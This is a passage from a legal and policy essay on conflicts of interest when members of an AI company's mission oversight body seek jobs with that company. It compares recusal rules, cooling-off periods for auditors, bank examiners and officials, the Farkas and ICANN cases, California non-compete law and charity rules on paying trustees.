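Neither Delaware case fits a mission oversight body exactly. Both involved people who owed duties to stockholders in the sale or merger of a company, and in *Mindbody* a judge could measure the loss as the difference between two share prices. If a trustee reviews a company's safety testing too leniently because she hopes to work there, no comparable price exists to measure the harm, and perhaps nobody has a right to sue.

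Another part of the *Mindbody* appeal concerns the prospective employer. The trial judge had also held Vista liable for helping Stollmeyer mislead stockholders, because its staff had read the company's incomplete account of the sale and failed to correct it. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that Vista's silence did not amount to knowingly taking part in Stollmeyer's breach, even though the merger agreement required Vista to report omissions. By the same reasoning, a company that quietly recruits one of its overseers would probably not be liable just for staying silent about the talks. An oversight body that wants management, as well as the member, to disclose such talks would need to get management's promise in advance, with a stated consequence for breaking it.

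### How recusal works

Suppose a chief executive asks a member of a five-person oversight trust whether she would consider running the company's policy team, and she says she'd like to hear more. Under a rule modelled on the federal one, her recusal begins with that answer and involves several steps.

She first gives written notice to the trust's chair, or to its outside lawyer if the chair is involved, with the date of the approach and the name of the person who made it. The notice should not go to managers, because they already know about the talks and have reason to keep them quiet. Once notified, the other trustees can review upcoming items and decide which ones she must stay out of.

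Next, the trust's secretary stops sending her papers on those items. Otherwise, even if she never votes, she could learn of the trustees' private doubts about a director and take that knowledge into her new job. She should also lose access to shared folders and message threads, where a small body is likely to do much of its work.

At the meeting, she leaves before the discussion starts. Staying but abstaining from the vote would not meet the federal standard, because the statute covers recommendations, advice and investigation as well as decisions. Colleagues may still call her afterwards for her opinion, out of habit. The regulation covers this in an example about a Food and Drug Administration drug reviewer who is discussing a job with the applicant. The reviewer may hand the file to a colleague, but may also need to tell the others about the recusal so that they don't ask for advice on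 the application.

The trust then needs a record of when she gave notice, which papers she did not receive, when she left the room and who made the decision. Federal rules do not require ordinary employees to file a written recusal, although in one example in LegalFix's copy of the rules, an ethics official or the heads of an agency may order its general counsel to file one. The record matters more for an oversight body, because outsiders have few other ways to find out whether the recusal took place.

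Finally, someone else has to do her work. A government agency can reassign a file to another employee, but a trustee usually can't give her vote to a colleague, so the trust's rules have to cover her absence in advance. The rules can count her toward the quorum (the minimum number of members for a valid meeting) without letting her vote, and they can provide for an alternate. The trustees or an outside body should choose the alternate, not management.

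### Where recusal falls short

Recusal works best when the conflict concerns one transaction. If a director's brother owns a building that the company wants to rent, the director can stay out of decisions about the lease and take part in everything else. A member of an oversight body who may join the company can't isolate the conflict this way, because all of the member's oversight work concerns that company.

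The federal rules give the example of a scientist who serves part-time, as most overseers do, on a panel that reviews research grants. Federal law has a category for such people, "special Government employees", whose temporary duties generally may not exceed 130 days in any 365, according to FLRA's *Conflict of Interest Statutes*. The scientist is discussing a job with a university that has no application before the panel. She can keep working, and must step aside only if the university applies. But when a trustee who oversees one company discusses a job there, all her oversight work concerns her prospective employer.

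If recusal would keep an employee away from matters "so central or critical" to the post that he or she could not properly do it, the regulation lets the agency allow leave, paid or unpaid, during the job search, or take other suitable action. The same approach suggests suspending a member of a company's oversight body from all its work for as long as the job talks last.

Copying the federal test poses a further problem because it depends on the employer's *financial* interests. If the trustee must decide whether to reappoint a director who often challenges the chief executive, the choice may have no predictable effect on the company's finances, so a literal version of the federal rule might allow her to vote. Yet she would want to please the chief executive, who could hire her. A rule for mission oversight therefore has to cover managers' interests as well as the company's finances, which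 means it would apply to nearly everything the trustee does.

Recusal can also leave a small body with too few members to act. If a trust has five seats and needs three trustees for a valid meeting, two vacancies and one recusal are enough to stop it from meeting. If the quorum were two, the remaining two trustees would have to agree on every decision, and either could block one by staying away. Anthropic's Trust had only three members for part of 2026, so such a shortage is plausible. The delay could benefit management, which keeps running the company in the meantime. It would also pressure the recused trustee's colleagues to let her back in or to interpret her conflict narrowly.

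Recusal also can't correct what the trustee did before she recused herself. If she had wanted the job since spring and the first conversation took place in August, she may have voted on several matters in between. The others could review those votes and hold some of them again without her, but they can't recover a question she decided not to ask in May. Reversing a decision may also be impractical once a director has taken a seat or the company has released a model. How much people soften their oversight before a move is a question for the empirical studies, but recusal would not prevent that even if the effect were large.

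A defender of recusal can reply that all this assumes an overseer with wide duties who spends months in talks. Some bodies do little more than elect directors once or twice a year. If the company approaches an overseer about a job just after an election, and the overseer reports it the same day, stays out of all the body's work, and either ends the talks or resigns within two weeks, there may be no decision for the conflict to affect. Part-time overseers can also resign more easily than civil servants, because they seldom depend on the fee for their living. On this view, a body can keep the benefit of sending experienced people into management if it accepts a short absence.

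The reply holds for narrow bodies but is weaker for a body whose members advise management and receive notice of major transactions throughout the year, as Anthropic's trustees do, because relevant business may come up in any two-week period. A quick resignation also leaves a seat to fill. A two-week deadline could even encourage the two sides to settle the job informally before anyone reports a conversation, so the rule would have to count the two weeks from the first reply about the job and require management to report that reply too.

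An overseer could go further and resign before discussing any job, like the political appointee who refused to talk until he had left the government. This avoids a conflict during the talks, though the overseer risks never getting the job. But if both sides expect an offer to follow the resignation, the overseer has the same reason to be lenient before resigning. Federal law also restricts what officials may do after they leave, and a compulsory wait of that kind can make the hoped-for job less valuable while the overseer is still in office.

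## Cooling-off periods for auditors and regulators

An example with invented figures shows how a compulsory wait reduces the value of a hoped-for job. Suppose an overseer believes that going easy on management would raise her chance of a $20 million job by five percentage points. Leniency is then worth $1 million to her on average. Suppose also that this prospect loses 40% of its value for each year she has to wait, since the managers who feel grateful to her may leave and the post may go to someone else. A one-year wait cuts the value of leniency to $600,000 and a two-year wait to $360,000. It would take six years to bring it below $50,000.

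The 40% is the weakest part of the calculation. Senior people at a fast-growing company receive much of their pay in shares, so the job could be worth more in two years than it is today. If the pay package grew by two-thirds a year, it would cancel the 40% loss, and the wait would have no effect. The five points are also an assumption, since a strict overseer might impress a future employer more than a lenient one. Researchers have studied this possibility among regulators. The calculation also leaves out the overseer's conscience and reputation, which may matter more to her than the money, and the harm her leniency does to everyone else.

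The wait also reduces what honest overseers can expect to earn. Suppose another overseer has a 10% chance of the same job whether or not she is lenient. That chance is worth $2 million, and a two-year wait reduces it to $720,000. Her loss of $1.28 million is twice the $640,000 that the wait takes off the reward for leniency. Some good candidates might refuse to serve on those terms.

The calculation also assumes that the overseer gets nothing from the company while she waits. If she could sign a contract on the day she left and work as a paid consultant for two years, waiting would hardly reduce her reward. The details of a cooling-off rule therefore matter as much as its length. The table compares six rules for auditors and public officials.

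| Rule | Who must wait | Barred work | Length | Who can waive it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act, section 206 (US) | Members of the audit team | Finance chief and other posts with influence over the accounts | One year, counted back from the start of an audit | The client's audit committee, in an emergency | The audit firm loses the client |
| Audit Directive, article 22a (EU) | Key audit partners and other qualified auditors on the audit | Senior management, audit committee and non-executive board seats | One year; two for key partners at listed companies, banks and insurers | Nobody, under the article itself | Each member state decides |
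| Ethical Standard for auditors (UK) | Partners with a leading role in the audit | Director or key manager | Two years | No general waiver | The audit firm must resign |
| 12 U.S.C. 1820(k) (US) | Senior bank examiners | Employee, officer, director or consultant of the bank or its parent | One year | The head of the agency | An industry ban of up to five years, a fine of up to $250,000, or both |
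| 18 U.S.C. 207 (US) | Executive branch officials | No job as such, only contacting the government for an employer | One or two years; permanent for some matters | The Office of Government Ethics, for some senior posts | Fines and up to five years in prison |
| Business Appointment Rules (UK) | Ministers and civil servants | Any job that the government or its advisers want delayed or limited | Up to two years | Case-by-case approval or advice | Ministers may have to repay severance |

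### Auditors who join a client

Section 206 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act does not stop auditors from joining a client, but it can stop their former firm from auditing that client. The firm is barred if the client's chief executive, finance chief, controller or chief accounting officer worked for the firm and took any part in the client's audit during the year before the new audit began. Another provision of the U.S. Code makes it unlawful for the firm to issue an audit report in breach of this rule. The firm would lose the fee and the client would have to find a new auditor, so both have a reason to check the rule before an auditor takes a job with the client.

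The SEC's regulation implementing the section (SEC, 2021) covers more posts, including anyone in a "financial reporting oversight role", such as directors, the general counsel and the treasurer. A former partner of the audit firm must also have no capital in it, no influence over its operations and no income from it except fixed payments such as a fully funded pension. Otherwise the client's new executive would still have a stake in the firm that checks the executive's work.

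The one-year period rarely lasts exactly a year, because it depends on the audit calendar. The SEC treats each audit as starting the day after the company files its previous annual report. Suppose a company's financial year ends in December and it files its report every March 1. An audit manager who last works on its accounts in February 2026 can become its finance chief in January 2027, less than eleven months later. If she stays on the audit until April 2026, she has also worked on the next year's audit, and the audit firm would lose its independence if she joined the company at any time in 2027. She would have to wait until January 2028, about twenty months.

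The rule also exempts team members who spent ten hours or less on the audit, unless they were the lead partner or the partner who reviewed the lead's work. It exempts people who join the client through an unplanned merger, if the audit committee knows about their past role. The audit committee can also allow a hire in "an emergency or other unusual situation" if it decides that this serves investors. The directors on that committee would have to manage the change of auditor if they refused.

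Some of the rules for auditors may change. In May 2026, the SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, said the commission was preparing new guidance on auditors' conflicts of interest, according to Bloomberg Law's *Auditor Ethics Guidance Ready for a Refresh, SEC Official Says* (2026).

The EU restricts the auditor instead. Article 22a of its Audit Directive (reproduced by the legal database Better Regulation) requires member states to make key audit partners, broadly the partners responsible for an audit, wait at least one year before becoming senior managers, audit committee members or non-executive board members at the client. The minimum is two years if the client is a "public-interest entity", a category made up mostly of listed companies, banks and insurers. Other qualified auditors who worked on the audit must wait a year.

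The case summary *ECJ 24 March 2021, case C-950/19 (A)* (2021) explains that the EU's Court of Justice held, in a Finnish case, that an auditor takes up a position on concluding the employment contract, even if the work has not begun. An auditor therefore cannot get around such a rule by signing a contract at once and starting work later. The ruling matters for the sum above, since a signed contract removes most of the uncertainty that makes a distant job worth less.

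The Directive also restricts moves in the opposite direction, from auditing into oversight. "Non-practitioners", who help govern the public bodies that oversee auditors, must first have spent three years without carrying out audits or working for an audit firm (EUR-Lex, 2026). That is a year longer than the longest wait before an auditor can join a client. The independence tests for company directors have the same imbalance.

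Britain uses both methods. It adopted the Directive's waiting periods while it was an EU member. The Financial Reporting Council's Ethical Standard for auditors has also long required a firm to resign if a partner who had a leading role in a client's audit becomes a director or key manager of that client within two years. The firm can't return until the two years are over or the former partner has left the client. The latest edition took effect on December 15, 2024, according to *FRC publishes Revised Ethical Standard 2024* by ICAS, the Scottish accountants' professional body.

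### Bank examiners and other officials

The American rule closest to one for a trustee who oversees a single company is 12 U.S.C. 1820(k), which covers senior bank examiners. Congress passed it in 2004, after Riggs Bank hired the federal examiner who had led its supervision. For one year after leaving the agency, senior examiners may not knowingly accept pay as an employee, officer, director or consultant from a bank they examined, or from a company that controls it.

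The one-year restriction applies only to examiners likely to have formed a close relationship with a bank. *One-Year Post-Employment Restrictions for Senior Examiners* (2005), published by four banking agencies in the Federal Register, defines a senior examiner as someone with continuing, broad and lead responsibility for a bank, who spends a substantial part of the job on it and routinely deals with its staff. The examiner must have held that role for at least two of their last twelve months at the agency. An examiner who leads a review of a bank's computer systems, or who divides the year among many banks, can join one of those banks immediately after leaving the agency. A trustee who oversees only one company would fit the definition of a senior examiner quite well.

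A former examiner may join a consulting firm that works for a bank they examined, as long as they do none of that work. They may also take a job at one of the bank's sister companies, though not at the parent that controls both. An AI company with a similar gap in its rules could hire a trustee through a subsidiary.

The head of the agency may waive the rule in an individual case after finding that the waiver would not affect the integrity of the agency's supervision. At the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, the chairperson must certify this finding in writing, according to eCFR's *One-year post-employment restriction*. The agencies expected to grant waivers only in special circumstances. It helps that the waiver comes from the agency whose work is at risk, not from the bank that wants to hire.

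If a former examiner breaks the rule, the agency must seek a penalty, although the examiner can ask for a hearing first. The maximum fine of $250,000 is small compared with a $20 million job. An order that removes the examiner from the new post and bars him or her from banking for up to five years is much more serious. The bank faces no penalty under the rule, which places no obligations on banking organisations, according to the Federal Register. A banking trade association endorsed the draft rule without asking for any changes.

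The general federal law on former officials, 18 U.S.C. 207, mostly lets them take any job but restricts whom they may contact afterwards. Former officials may never try to influence the government on an employer's behalf about a specific contract, investigation or similar matter that they worked on personally and substantially. The ban lasts two years for matters that were only under their responsibility during their last year in office. Senior officials also may not lobby their old department on any matter for one year. For the most senior, such as cabinet secretaries, this period is two years and the ban also covers lobbying senior officials elsewhere in the executive branch. Wilful violations can bring up to five years in prison.

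The law generally allows a former official to advise a new employer behind the scenes, so she can explain how officials in her old department think and let a colleague contact them. A similar rule for a trust would let a trustee join management immediately but bar her from arguing management's case to the remaining trustees. This would protect them from lobbying by a friend after the move, but it would not reduce the reward for being lenient toward management beforehand.

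Britain's Business Appointment Rules are meant to stop former ministers and officials from profiting from their knowledge and contacts in government, according to Civil Service World's *Revolving-doors shakeup*. For two years after leaving office, ministers and the most senior officials must seek advice before taking a job. They are usually allowed to take it on conditions, such as waiting some months or not lobbying the government. For decades, the independent Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) gave this advice but could not enforce it.

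The government closed ACOBA on October 13, 2025 (*ACOBA's closure*, 2025). Former ministers now apply to the prime minister's independent adviser on ministerial standards, Sir Laurie Magnus. The Civil Service Commission advises on applications from officials at the rank of director general or above, and from diplomats and special advisers of equivalent rank. Departments still handle the vast majority of applications themselves, according to the Commission's *Advising on exits* (2025).

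Under the reform, the government will now expect a former minister to repay any severance after a serious breach, as the Cabinet Office minister Thomas-Symonds (2025) told Parliament. Severance is normally a quarter of the annual ministerial salary, so a bank or technology company could easily offer enough to cover the loss. ACOBA's last interim chair, Isabel Doverty, welcomed the reform but warned in a letter that restructuring would not be enough, according to Civil Service World's *Reforms alone not enough, warns final Acoba chair*. The main sanction is still publicity, which can hurt a former minister who hopes to return to politics but has little effect on one who is leaving public life for good.

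### Adam Farkas and the European Banking Authority

Most of these rules try to limit the harm from a move without delaying it for long. A 2019 case shows how hard that is. Adam Farkas was executive director of the European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that writes detailed rules for banks and runs stress tests on them. He left to become chief executive of the Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME), which represents large banks and lobbies the EBA.

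The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, found that a recruiter approached Farkas on April 18, 2019, and that AFME interviewed him between May and July. During that time he continued all his duties, including work on new capital rules for banks. AFME offered him the job on July 29. He told the EBA's chair on August 1 and asked the next day for permission to take the job.

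The EBA could have refused. Under article 16 of the EU's Staff Regulations, an institution may forbid a job within two years of an official's departure if it relates to his or her last three years of work and could conflict with the institution's legitimate interests. The EBA agreed that the potential conflict was "very significant", but it also gave weight to Farkas's right to work. It approved the move with conditions:

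- For the rest of his time at the EBA, he would do only administrative work, and he would spend the last three months on paid leave.
- For two years after joining AFME, he could not lobby EBA staff or contact them professionally.
- For 18 months after leaving the EBA, he could not help AFME or its members on topics he had worked on in his last three years there.
- He could never disclose or exploit confidential information from his time at the EBA.

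Farkas started at AFME on February 1, 2020. Change Finance, a coalition of civil society groups, had already complained to the Ombudsman, Emily O'Reilly. It argued that refusing to let Farkas take the AFME job would still have left him free to work elsewhere.

In May 2020 O'Reilly found maladministration on two counts. She found that the EBA should have forbidden the move, writing that if this case did not justify a ban, "no move would". She also found that it should have cut off Farkas's access to confidential information as soon as it learned of his plans. It had waited until September 23, more than seven weeks after he told the chair.

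Her main objection was that nobody could check whether Farkas was keeping to the conditions. The EBA could see whether he came to its meetings, but not whether he was advising AFME's staff on what to say there. Even if he meant to keep what he knew secret, it would influence his decisions. The EBA itself had said that Farkas was primarily responsible for applying the restrictions. By the time of the finding, the EBA could no longer withdraw its permission, because he had already acted on it.

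O'Reilly recommended that the EBA forbid some moves for a limited time, such as two years, and tell applicants for senior posts how it would decide which moves to forbid. The EBA accepted her recommendations. It made suspending access the normal response when someone plans to take a job in the financial sector, and it began to summarise the restrictions in job advertisements. It also refused Farkas permission to become a non-executive director of a British financial lobby group, according to the European Ombudsman's *Decision in case 2168/2019/KR*. Change Finance still worried that the EBA would put the right to work first in later cases.

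The inquiry did not establish that Farkas had leaked anything or favoured the banks while he was at the EBA. O'Reilly based her finding on the risk and the damage to public trust. Her reasoning applies only partly to a trustee who joins the company they oversaw, because the secrets at risk belong to the trustees, not the company. But conditions on the new job would be even harder to check, because the former trustee would work every day with the people who want to know those secrets.

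### Whom the rule should bind

A cooling-off rule can bind the person moving or the company hiring, or it can disqualify the overseeing firm, as section 206 does. For Anthropic and OpenAI, both headquartered in San Francisco, the choice depends partly on California law. Section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code voids "every contract by which anyone is restrained" from engaging in a lawful profession, trade or business, with exceptions mainly for people who sell a business or leave a partnership. Section 16600 does not affect cooling-off periods that Congress writes into statute, because they are not contracts, but a trust or nonprofit board has to rely on agreements and internal rules.

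The most direct agreement is with the overseer, who promises on joining the body not to work for the company for two years after leaving. The examiner rule and the EU's audit rule also restrict the individual. An overseer's promise is easy to write, and a candidate who dislikes it can turn down the role. However, the body would have to enforce it against someone who no longer answers to it.

Such a promise would probably be unenforceable in California. In *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* (2008), a tax manager at an accounting firm had agreed that for 18 months after leaving he would not do the same kind of work for clients he had recently served. The firm argued that the law should allow narrow restraints that left a person free to do most other work, but the California Supreme Court refused to create that exception. Change Finance had similarly argued that Farkas would lose only one possible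 job, and O'Reilly thought a ban proportionate, but that argument is much weaker in California.

A trust could reply that *Edwards* involved an employer protecting its business, while a trustee is not an employee and the trust has no customers to protect. That may be right, but the statute uses the broad word "anyone", and its exceptions do not mention public missions. Legislation that took effect in 2024 also requires courts to read the section broadly and lets employees and applicants sue employers over void non-compete terms. Making overseers forfeit pay if they take the job, instead of banning them from taking it, may not help, since the California Supreme Court held in *Muggill v. Reuben H. Donnelley* (1965) that a company could not end a retired employee's pension for joining a competitor. A trust has more freedom to restrict its members while they are in office, for instance by forbidding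 them to discuss future jobs.

The alternative is for the company to promise the oversight body that it will not hire a member until two years after that member leaves the body. None of the six rules in the table works mainly this way, but the approach suits a body that oversees only one company. A single promise covers all present and future members, and it binds the management that might otherwise use a job as a reward. The company can still be held accountable if it breaks the promise, but the promise has little value unless someone outside management can enforce it.

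California courts have been more tolerant of restraints between businesses. In *Ixchel Pharma v. Biogen* (2020), a drug company had agreed in a settlement with Biogen to stop working with Ixchel on a treatment. The California Supreme Court held that section 16600 does not automatically void such a restraint. Courts must instead apply a "rule of reason" and ask whether the agreement promotes competition more than it harms it. A promise not to hire a handful of former trustees would have almost no effect on competition, because they could still work for any other AI company.

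However, a no-hire promise also limits where a person can work, which makes it look more like *Edwards*. In *VL Systems v. Unisen* (2007), a California appeal court refused to enforce a clause that barred a consulting firm's client from hiring the firm's employees. The client had hired someone who had never worked on its project, and the court left open whether a narrower clause might be enforceable. The 2024 legislation added that section 16600 can apply even when the person restrained is not a party to the contract. A no-hire clause that covers only people who oversaw the company, has a fixed end date and states its reason has a better chance of being enforced than a promise by the trustee, but enforcement would still be uncertain.

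A company could adopt a policy of not hiring recent overseers, without promising anyone that it will keep the policy. This carries less legal risk because employers are generally free to set qualifications for their own senior posts. But management could drop the policy as soon as it wanted to hire a trustee. Putting the rule in the company's charter would make it harder to drop, but Delaware courts treat a charter as a contract among stockholders, so a rejected candidate could try to argue that section 16600 applies. California nonprofits such as ICANN, which coordinates internet domain names, and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, face the same choice when a trustee wants a staff job.

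Section 206 avoids most of this trouble because it lets the auditor take the job and the client offer it. It restricts the business relationship between the audit firm and the client instead. A private rule like this would have the best chance under California law, although a court might still object if the restriction were so severe that it effectively banned the hire.

It is also the hardest to transfer to a mission oversight body. A company that loses its auditor can hire another, and the public still gets an independent audit. But an AI company usually has only one trust or nonprofit parent. If that body lost its powers whenever a member joined management, management could get rid of its overseer by hiring one trustee. The loss would have to fall on the company instead, which could, for example, lose its right to comment on who fills the vacant seat. Members could still take management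 jobs, but management would lose some influence over the oversight body each time it hired one.

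## Charity and foundation trustees who become paid staff

Auditors and bank examiners usually have to wait before joining an organisation they checked. Charity law relies more on controlling pay than on waiting periods. Its starting rule is that trustees may not profit from their position without permission, and a salary counts as profit.

Lawyers usually trace the rule to an English trust case, *Keech v Sandford* (1726). A trustee held the lease of a market for a child. When the lease ran out, the landlord refused to renew it for the child, so the trustee took it for himself. The Lord Chancellor did not find that the trustee had cheated, but made him give up the lease and the profits, even though the child could never have had the lease. He reasoned that if trustees could keep such leases, few would be renewed for beneficiaries. The strict rule meant the court did not have to work out how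 hard the trustee had tried on the child's behalf. It is difficult in much the same way to work out how hard an overseer who hopes for a job at the company has tried to oversee it.

Company law has become much less strict about directors taking paid jobs. Stockholders expect to pay directors, and in Delaware a contract that makes a director an executive is usually safe from legal challenge if informed, disinterested directors approve it. A charity has no stockholders who could object, sue or sell their shares, and donors rarely see how it spends their money. English law therefore often requires a charity to get permission from outside the board before it employs a trustee.

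### Permission in England and Wales

The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, says in *Employing a trustee or connected person* (2025) that a charity needs a legal power to employ one of its trustees. If the charity's governing document clearly gives that power, the trustees can use it. If the document is silent or forbids such payments, the charity must apply to the Commission, even when the hire would plainly benefit the charity. If the charity ignores these rules, the person who was paid, or all the trustees together, may have to repay the money.

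Resigning first does not always remove the need for permission. The table shows what happens when the governing document contains no relevant power or ban.

| Situation | Does the charity need the Commission's authority? |
|---|---|
| A trustee takes a job and stays on the board | Yes, and the Commission will usually require the trustee to resign |
| A trustee resigns, or agrees to resign, after receiving the offer | Yes |
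| A trustee resigns before the offer but helped to create the job, describe it or set its pay | Yes |
| A trustee resigns before the offer and had no part in decisions about the job | No |
| An employee becomes a trustee | No |

In one of the Commission's examples, a former trustee becomes a charity's safeguarding lead. She resigned before the charity advertised the post, but she had taken part in the decisions to create it and set its pay. The charity therefore needs authority to employ her, even though she was not a trustee when she applied.

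The remaining trustees must also run a fair recruitment. They should check that the candidate did not influence them, directly or indirectly, to create or keep the job, and that the job description fits the charity's needs rather than a particular person. The candidate should not help write the description. The trustees have to make the final decision themselves, even if the charity's managers normally handle hiring. This last requirement would be very important in a company, because the managers who want to recruit an overseer would otherwise choose the candidate and sign the contract.

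A charity that applies for authority has to tell the Commission when the trustee resigned, what part they played in the recruitment, how the charity set the pay and how it will manage the person's performance. With the dates alone, outsiders could answer some questions about a move from oversight into management that they usually cannot. The charity may also have to name the trustee and the amount in its public accounts. A charitable company needs its members' approval as well as the Commission's authority if the contract guarantees, or may guarantee, at least two years' employment.

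The Commission considers the risk greatest when the trustee is the founder, the chair or a long-serving member, and when the job is senior and permanent. It worries mostly about what happens after the hire, when a paid trustee may dominate the board or colleagues may be unable to judge a fellow trustee's work. It therefore usually insists that the trustee resign. For the same reason, the rules place few restrictions on a trustee who resigns before applying for a post she had no part in creating. The charity needs no authority to employ her, and no fixed waiting period applies. The rules protect the recruitment from her influence, but they do little to stop her from spending her last year as a trustee going easy on the chief executive in the hope of a job.

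The charity rules still correct the imbalance in the stock exchange tests. A charity can appoint an employee as a trustee without the Charity Commission's authority unless its governing document forbids trustees to be employees or receive payment. The Commission warns about chief executives joining the board, and suggests inviting an employee with special knowledge to attend meetings without a vote. But outside permission is necessary only when a trustee takes a paid job at the charity.

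The English rules apply equally to jobs at a company that the charity owns or controls. A trustee of a charity with a software subsidiary could not avoid them by taking a salary from the subsidiary. This arrangement is the closest to a nonprofit parent that controls an AI company.

A small charity may have only one person nearby who understands its work, and that person may already be a trustee. The Commission's rules allow the charity to hire that person, but the process involves paperwork and some delay, so a critic might object that the rules make good people harder to hire. The Commission is stricter about paying trustees for being trustees. Under *Paying a trustee for carrying out trustee duties*, the charity must be able to show that payment has a clear and significant advantage over every other option, such as recruiting more trustees or hiring a temporary employee.

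### American tax law on excess benefits

American tax law limits how much a charity may pay its insiders but mostly leaves it free to hire them. Before 1996, if an insider took too much, the only sanction the tax code specifically authorised was revoking the charity's tax exemption, which would hurt the people the charity served as well as the insider. Section 4958 of the Internal Revenue Code added a tax on the insider.

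The tax applies to an "excess benefit", the amount by which a payment to an insider exceeds the value of what the charity gets in return. The law calls the insider a "disqualified person", although that person may still take the job. eCFR's *Definition of disqualified person* covers anyone who could exercise substantial influence over the organisation at any time in the five years before the payment. This automatically includes every voting member of the governing body, so a trustee who left the board in June 2022 and signed an employment contract in December 2026 would still count.

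The five-year look-back is longer than the three years in the American stock exchange tests, and it covers moves from the board to a paid job, which those tests do not. It also removes, for recent trustees, an exemption that other new employees have. Section 4958 does not apply to fixed payments under a person's first contract with a charity if the person was not an insider just before signing it. An outsider can therefore negotiate a generous fixed salary as chief executive without risking the tax, but a recent trustee who negotiated the same salary would have to be able to show that the work was worth it.

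Suppose a charity pays a former trustee $900,000 a year for work worth $600,000, an excess of $300,000. According to the IRS's *Taxes on Excess Benefit Transactions*, she owes a tax of 25% of the excess, or $75,000, and must also correct the transaction, essentially by returning the excess. If she doesn't do so before the IRS assesses the tax or mails her a notice of deficiency, she owes a further 200%, or $600,000. The board members who approved the payment owe 10% between them if they knew it was excessive and had no reasonable excuse. That would be $30,000, but the law caps their share at $20,000 per transaction. A board member who properly opposed the payment owes nothing.

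A charity can gain some protection by following a set procedure, which the IRS's *Rebuttable presumption* reduces to three conditions:

- people with no conflict of interest approve the pay in advance;
- they rely on suitable data about what comparable jobs pay;
- they record their reasons at the time.

The IRS must then presume that the pay is reasonable, and can overturn the presumption only with enough evidence against the data the board relied on. According to the IRS's *Excise Taxes* (2024), a technical guide to this section of the tax code, the candidate's relatives, anyone who works under the candidate and anyone whose own pay the candidate approves cannot take part in the decision. Nor can a member who approves the candidate's pay while the candidate approves a benefit for that member. The candidate may answer questions but must leave before the debate and the vote. The record has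 to show the terms, the date, who was present and who voted.

This procedure produces good evidence about the pay but almost none about the period before the job offer. The law does not cover whether the trustee was lenient toward management or who first suggested the job. It also allows comparisons with taxable businesses, so if technology companies pay $20 million for similar work, a charity could in principle pay a former trustee $20 million without any of it counting as excess. A senior job at market pay is already a large reward for leniency, and section 4958 limits only the part of the reward above market pay.

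The law's treatment of subsidiaries is more useful for mission oversight. A payment from a company that the charity controls counts as a payment from the charity. Control of a corporation means owning more than 50% of its stock, by vote or by value. A charity that owns a minority of the shares but has special rights to appoint directors may or may not meet this test, which matters for a structure like OpenAI's. The law also judges influence separately for each organisation in a group, so a director of a charity's subsidiary does not automatically count as an insider of the charity.

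Section 4958 does not cover private foundations, which typically depend on one donor or family. A different part of the tax code restricts their dealings with insiders but allows reasonable pay for certain services.

### California's limit on paid directors

California also limits "interested persons" to 49% of the directors of a *nonprofit* public benefit corporation, according to Public.Law's *Corporations Code section 5227*. These corporations are mostly charities, and the rule does not apply to for-profit public benefit corporations like Anthropic. Interested persons are people the corporation is paying for work done in the previous 12 months, whether as employees, contractors or in another role, and their close relatives. Reasonable pay for serving as a director does not count.

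Three directors may be interested persons on a board of seven, but only one on a board of four, because two would be 50%. If a director on a seven-member board becomes the charity's head of research while three other directors are already on the payroll, the charity has to change its board. If she gives up her seat when she takes the job, the limit does not affect her. A court can order the charity to elect more directors, enlarge the board or remove someone, but a breach does not invalidate the charity's contracts.

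California's limit prevents paid insiders from forming a majority of the board, roughly as the NYSE does by requiring a majority of independent directors. However, its definition of an insider is much narrower than the exchange's. It counts only pay from "the corporation", so it would apparently not cover a director paid by a company that the charity owns, however large the salary. So in theory, a nonprofit parent could satisfy the limit with a board made up mainly of its subsidiary's executives. The English rules and section 4958 both cover pay from a subsidiary.

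### ICANN's chair and the new domains

None of these laws prevented a much-criticised move by the chair of ICANN, the California domain-name nonprofit. On June 20, 2011, ICANN's board voted to let organisations apply for new domain endings to sit alongside .com and .org. Its chair, Peter Dengate Thrush, had pushed for the decision. His term ended on June 24, and by July 18 he had become executive chairman of Top Level Domain Holdings, a London-listed company that planned to apply for potentially dozens of the new endings (Murphy 2011, *Former ICANN chair joins M+M*).

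He received options to buy 15 million shares at 8 pence each, close to the market price, which he could exercise in stages over three years. Each penny the share price rose above 8 pence would add £150,000 to the options' value. The company had almost no revenue, and its prospects depended on winning approvals from the organisation he had just left.

The timing of the vote had already caused an argument. Mike Silber, a director who dissented, complained of "ego-driven deadlines", which Murphy took as a reference to Dengate Thrush and another supporter whose term was about to end. Dengate Thrush had long supported the expansion, and people in the industry expected him to join some domain company, so the complaint does not show that he voted with a job in mind. When Murphy asked at a press conference in Singapore whether ICANN's leaders could join firms that would apply for new domains, the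 answer was essentially that nothing prevented it. They had signed confidentiality agreements, but ICANN had no rule on later employment.

Stéphane Van Gelder, who chaired one of ICANN's policy councils, suggested recruiting independent directors and barring them from the industry for a year after their terms. Murphy thought such a ban would be hard to apply to the existing board, which drew some of its members from domain companies by design. The vice chair, Bruce Tonkin, worked for the domain seller Melbourne IT and had recused himself from the vote. Murphy argued that it would make little sense to forbid Tonkin to work there after his term when he had been free to work there during it. This is a good objection for a board that represents an industry, but a much weaker one for a body whose members are supposed to be independent of the company throughout their terms.

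ICANN also faced pressure from the US government, which awarded the contract for running central parts of the domain name system. In September 2011, Senator Ron Wyden called for the next contract to include ethics rules similar to those for federal officials (Senator Ron Wyden's office, 2011). According to Corwin's *NTIA Actively Exploring Inclusion of Ethics and Conflict of Interest Provisions*, the responsible agency replied a week later that it was "actively exploring" how to require a clear and enforced policy.

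On December 8, 2011, ICANN's board adopted a rule that a director who approves an application for a new domain may not, for 12 months after the decision, take a job or contract with any company involved in that domain (*Approved Board Resolutions*, 2011). The board also tightened its recusal rules so that directors who are advising on an application, or are involved in it in any way, may not vote on it, join the discussion or receive information about it before the public does. If the board needs such a director's expertise, it may invite the director to a limited part of the discussion, but the minutes must identify the director and the subject.

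The new rule would not have stopped Dengate Thrush, because it covers only votes on particular applications. He had voted to open the programme, which affected the whole industry, and left before the board considered any application. The ban also runs from the vote, not from the director's departure. A director who approved a company's application in January 2013 and stayed on the board until February 2014 could have joined that company the next day. If an oversight trust copied the rule, the ban would seldom cover the trust's most important decisions, such as choosing a director, because they rarely concern a single application or transaction.

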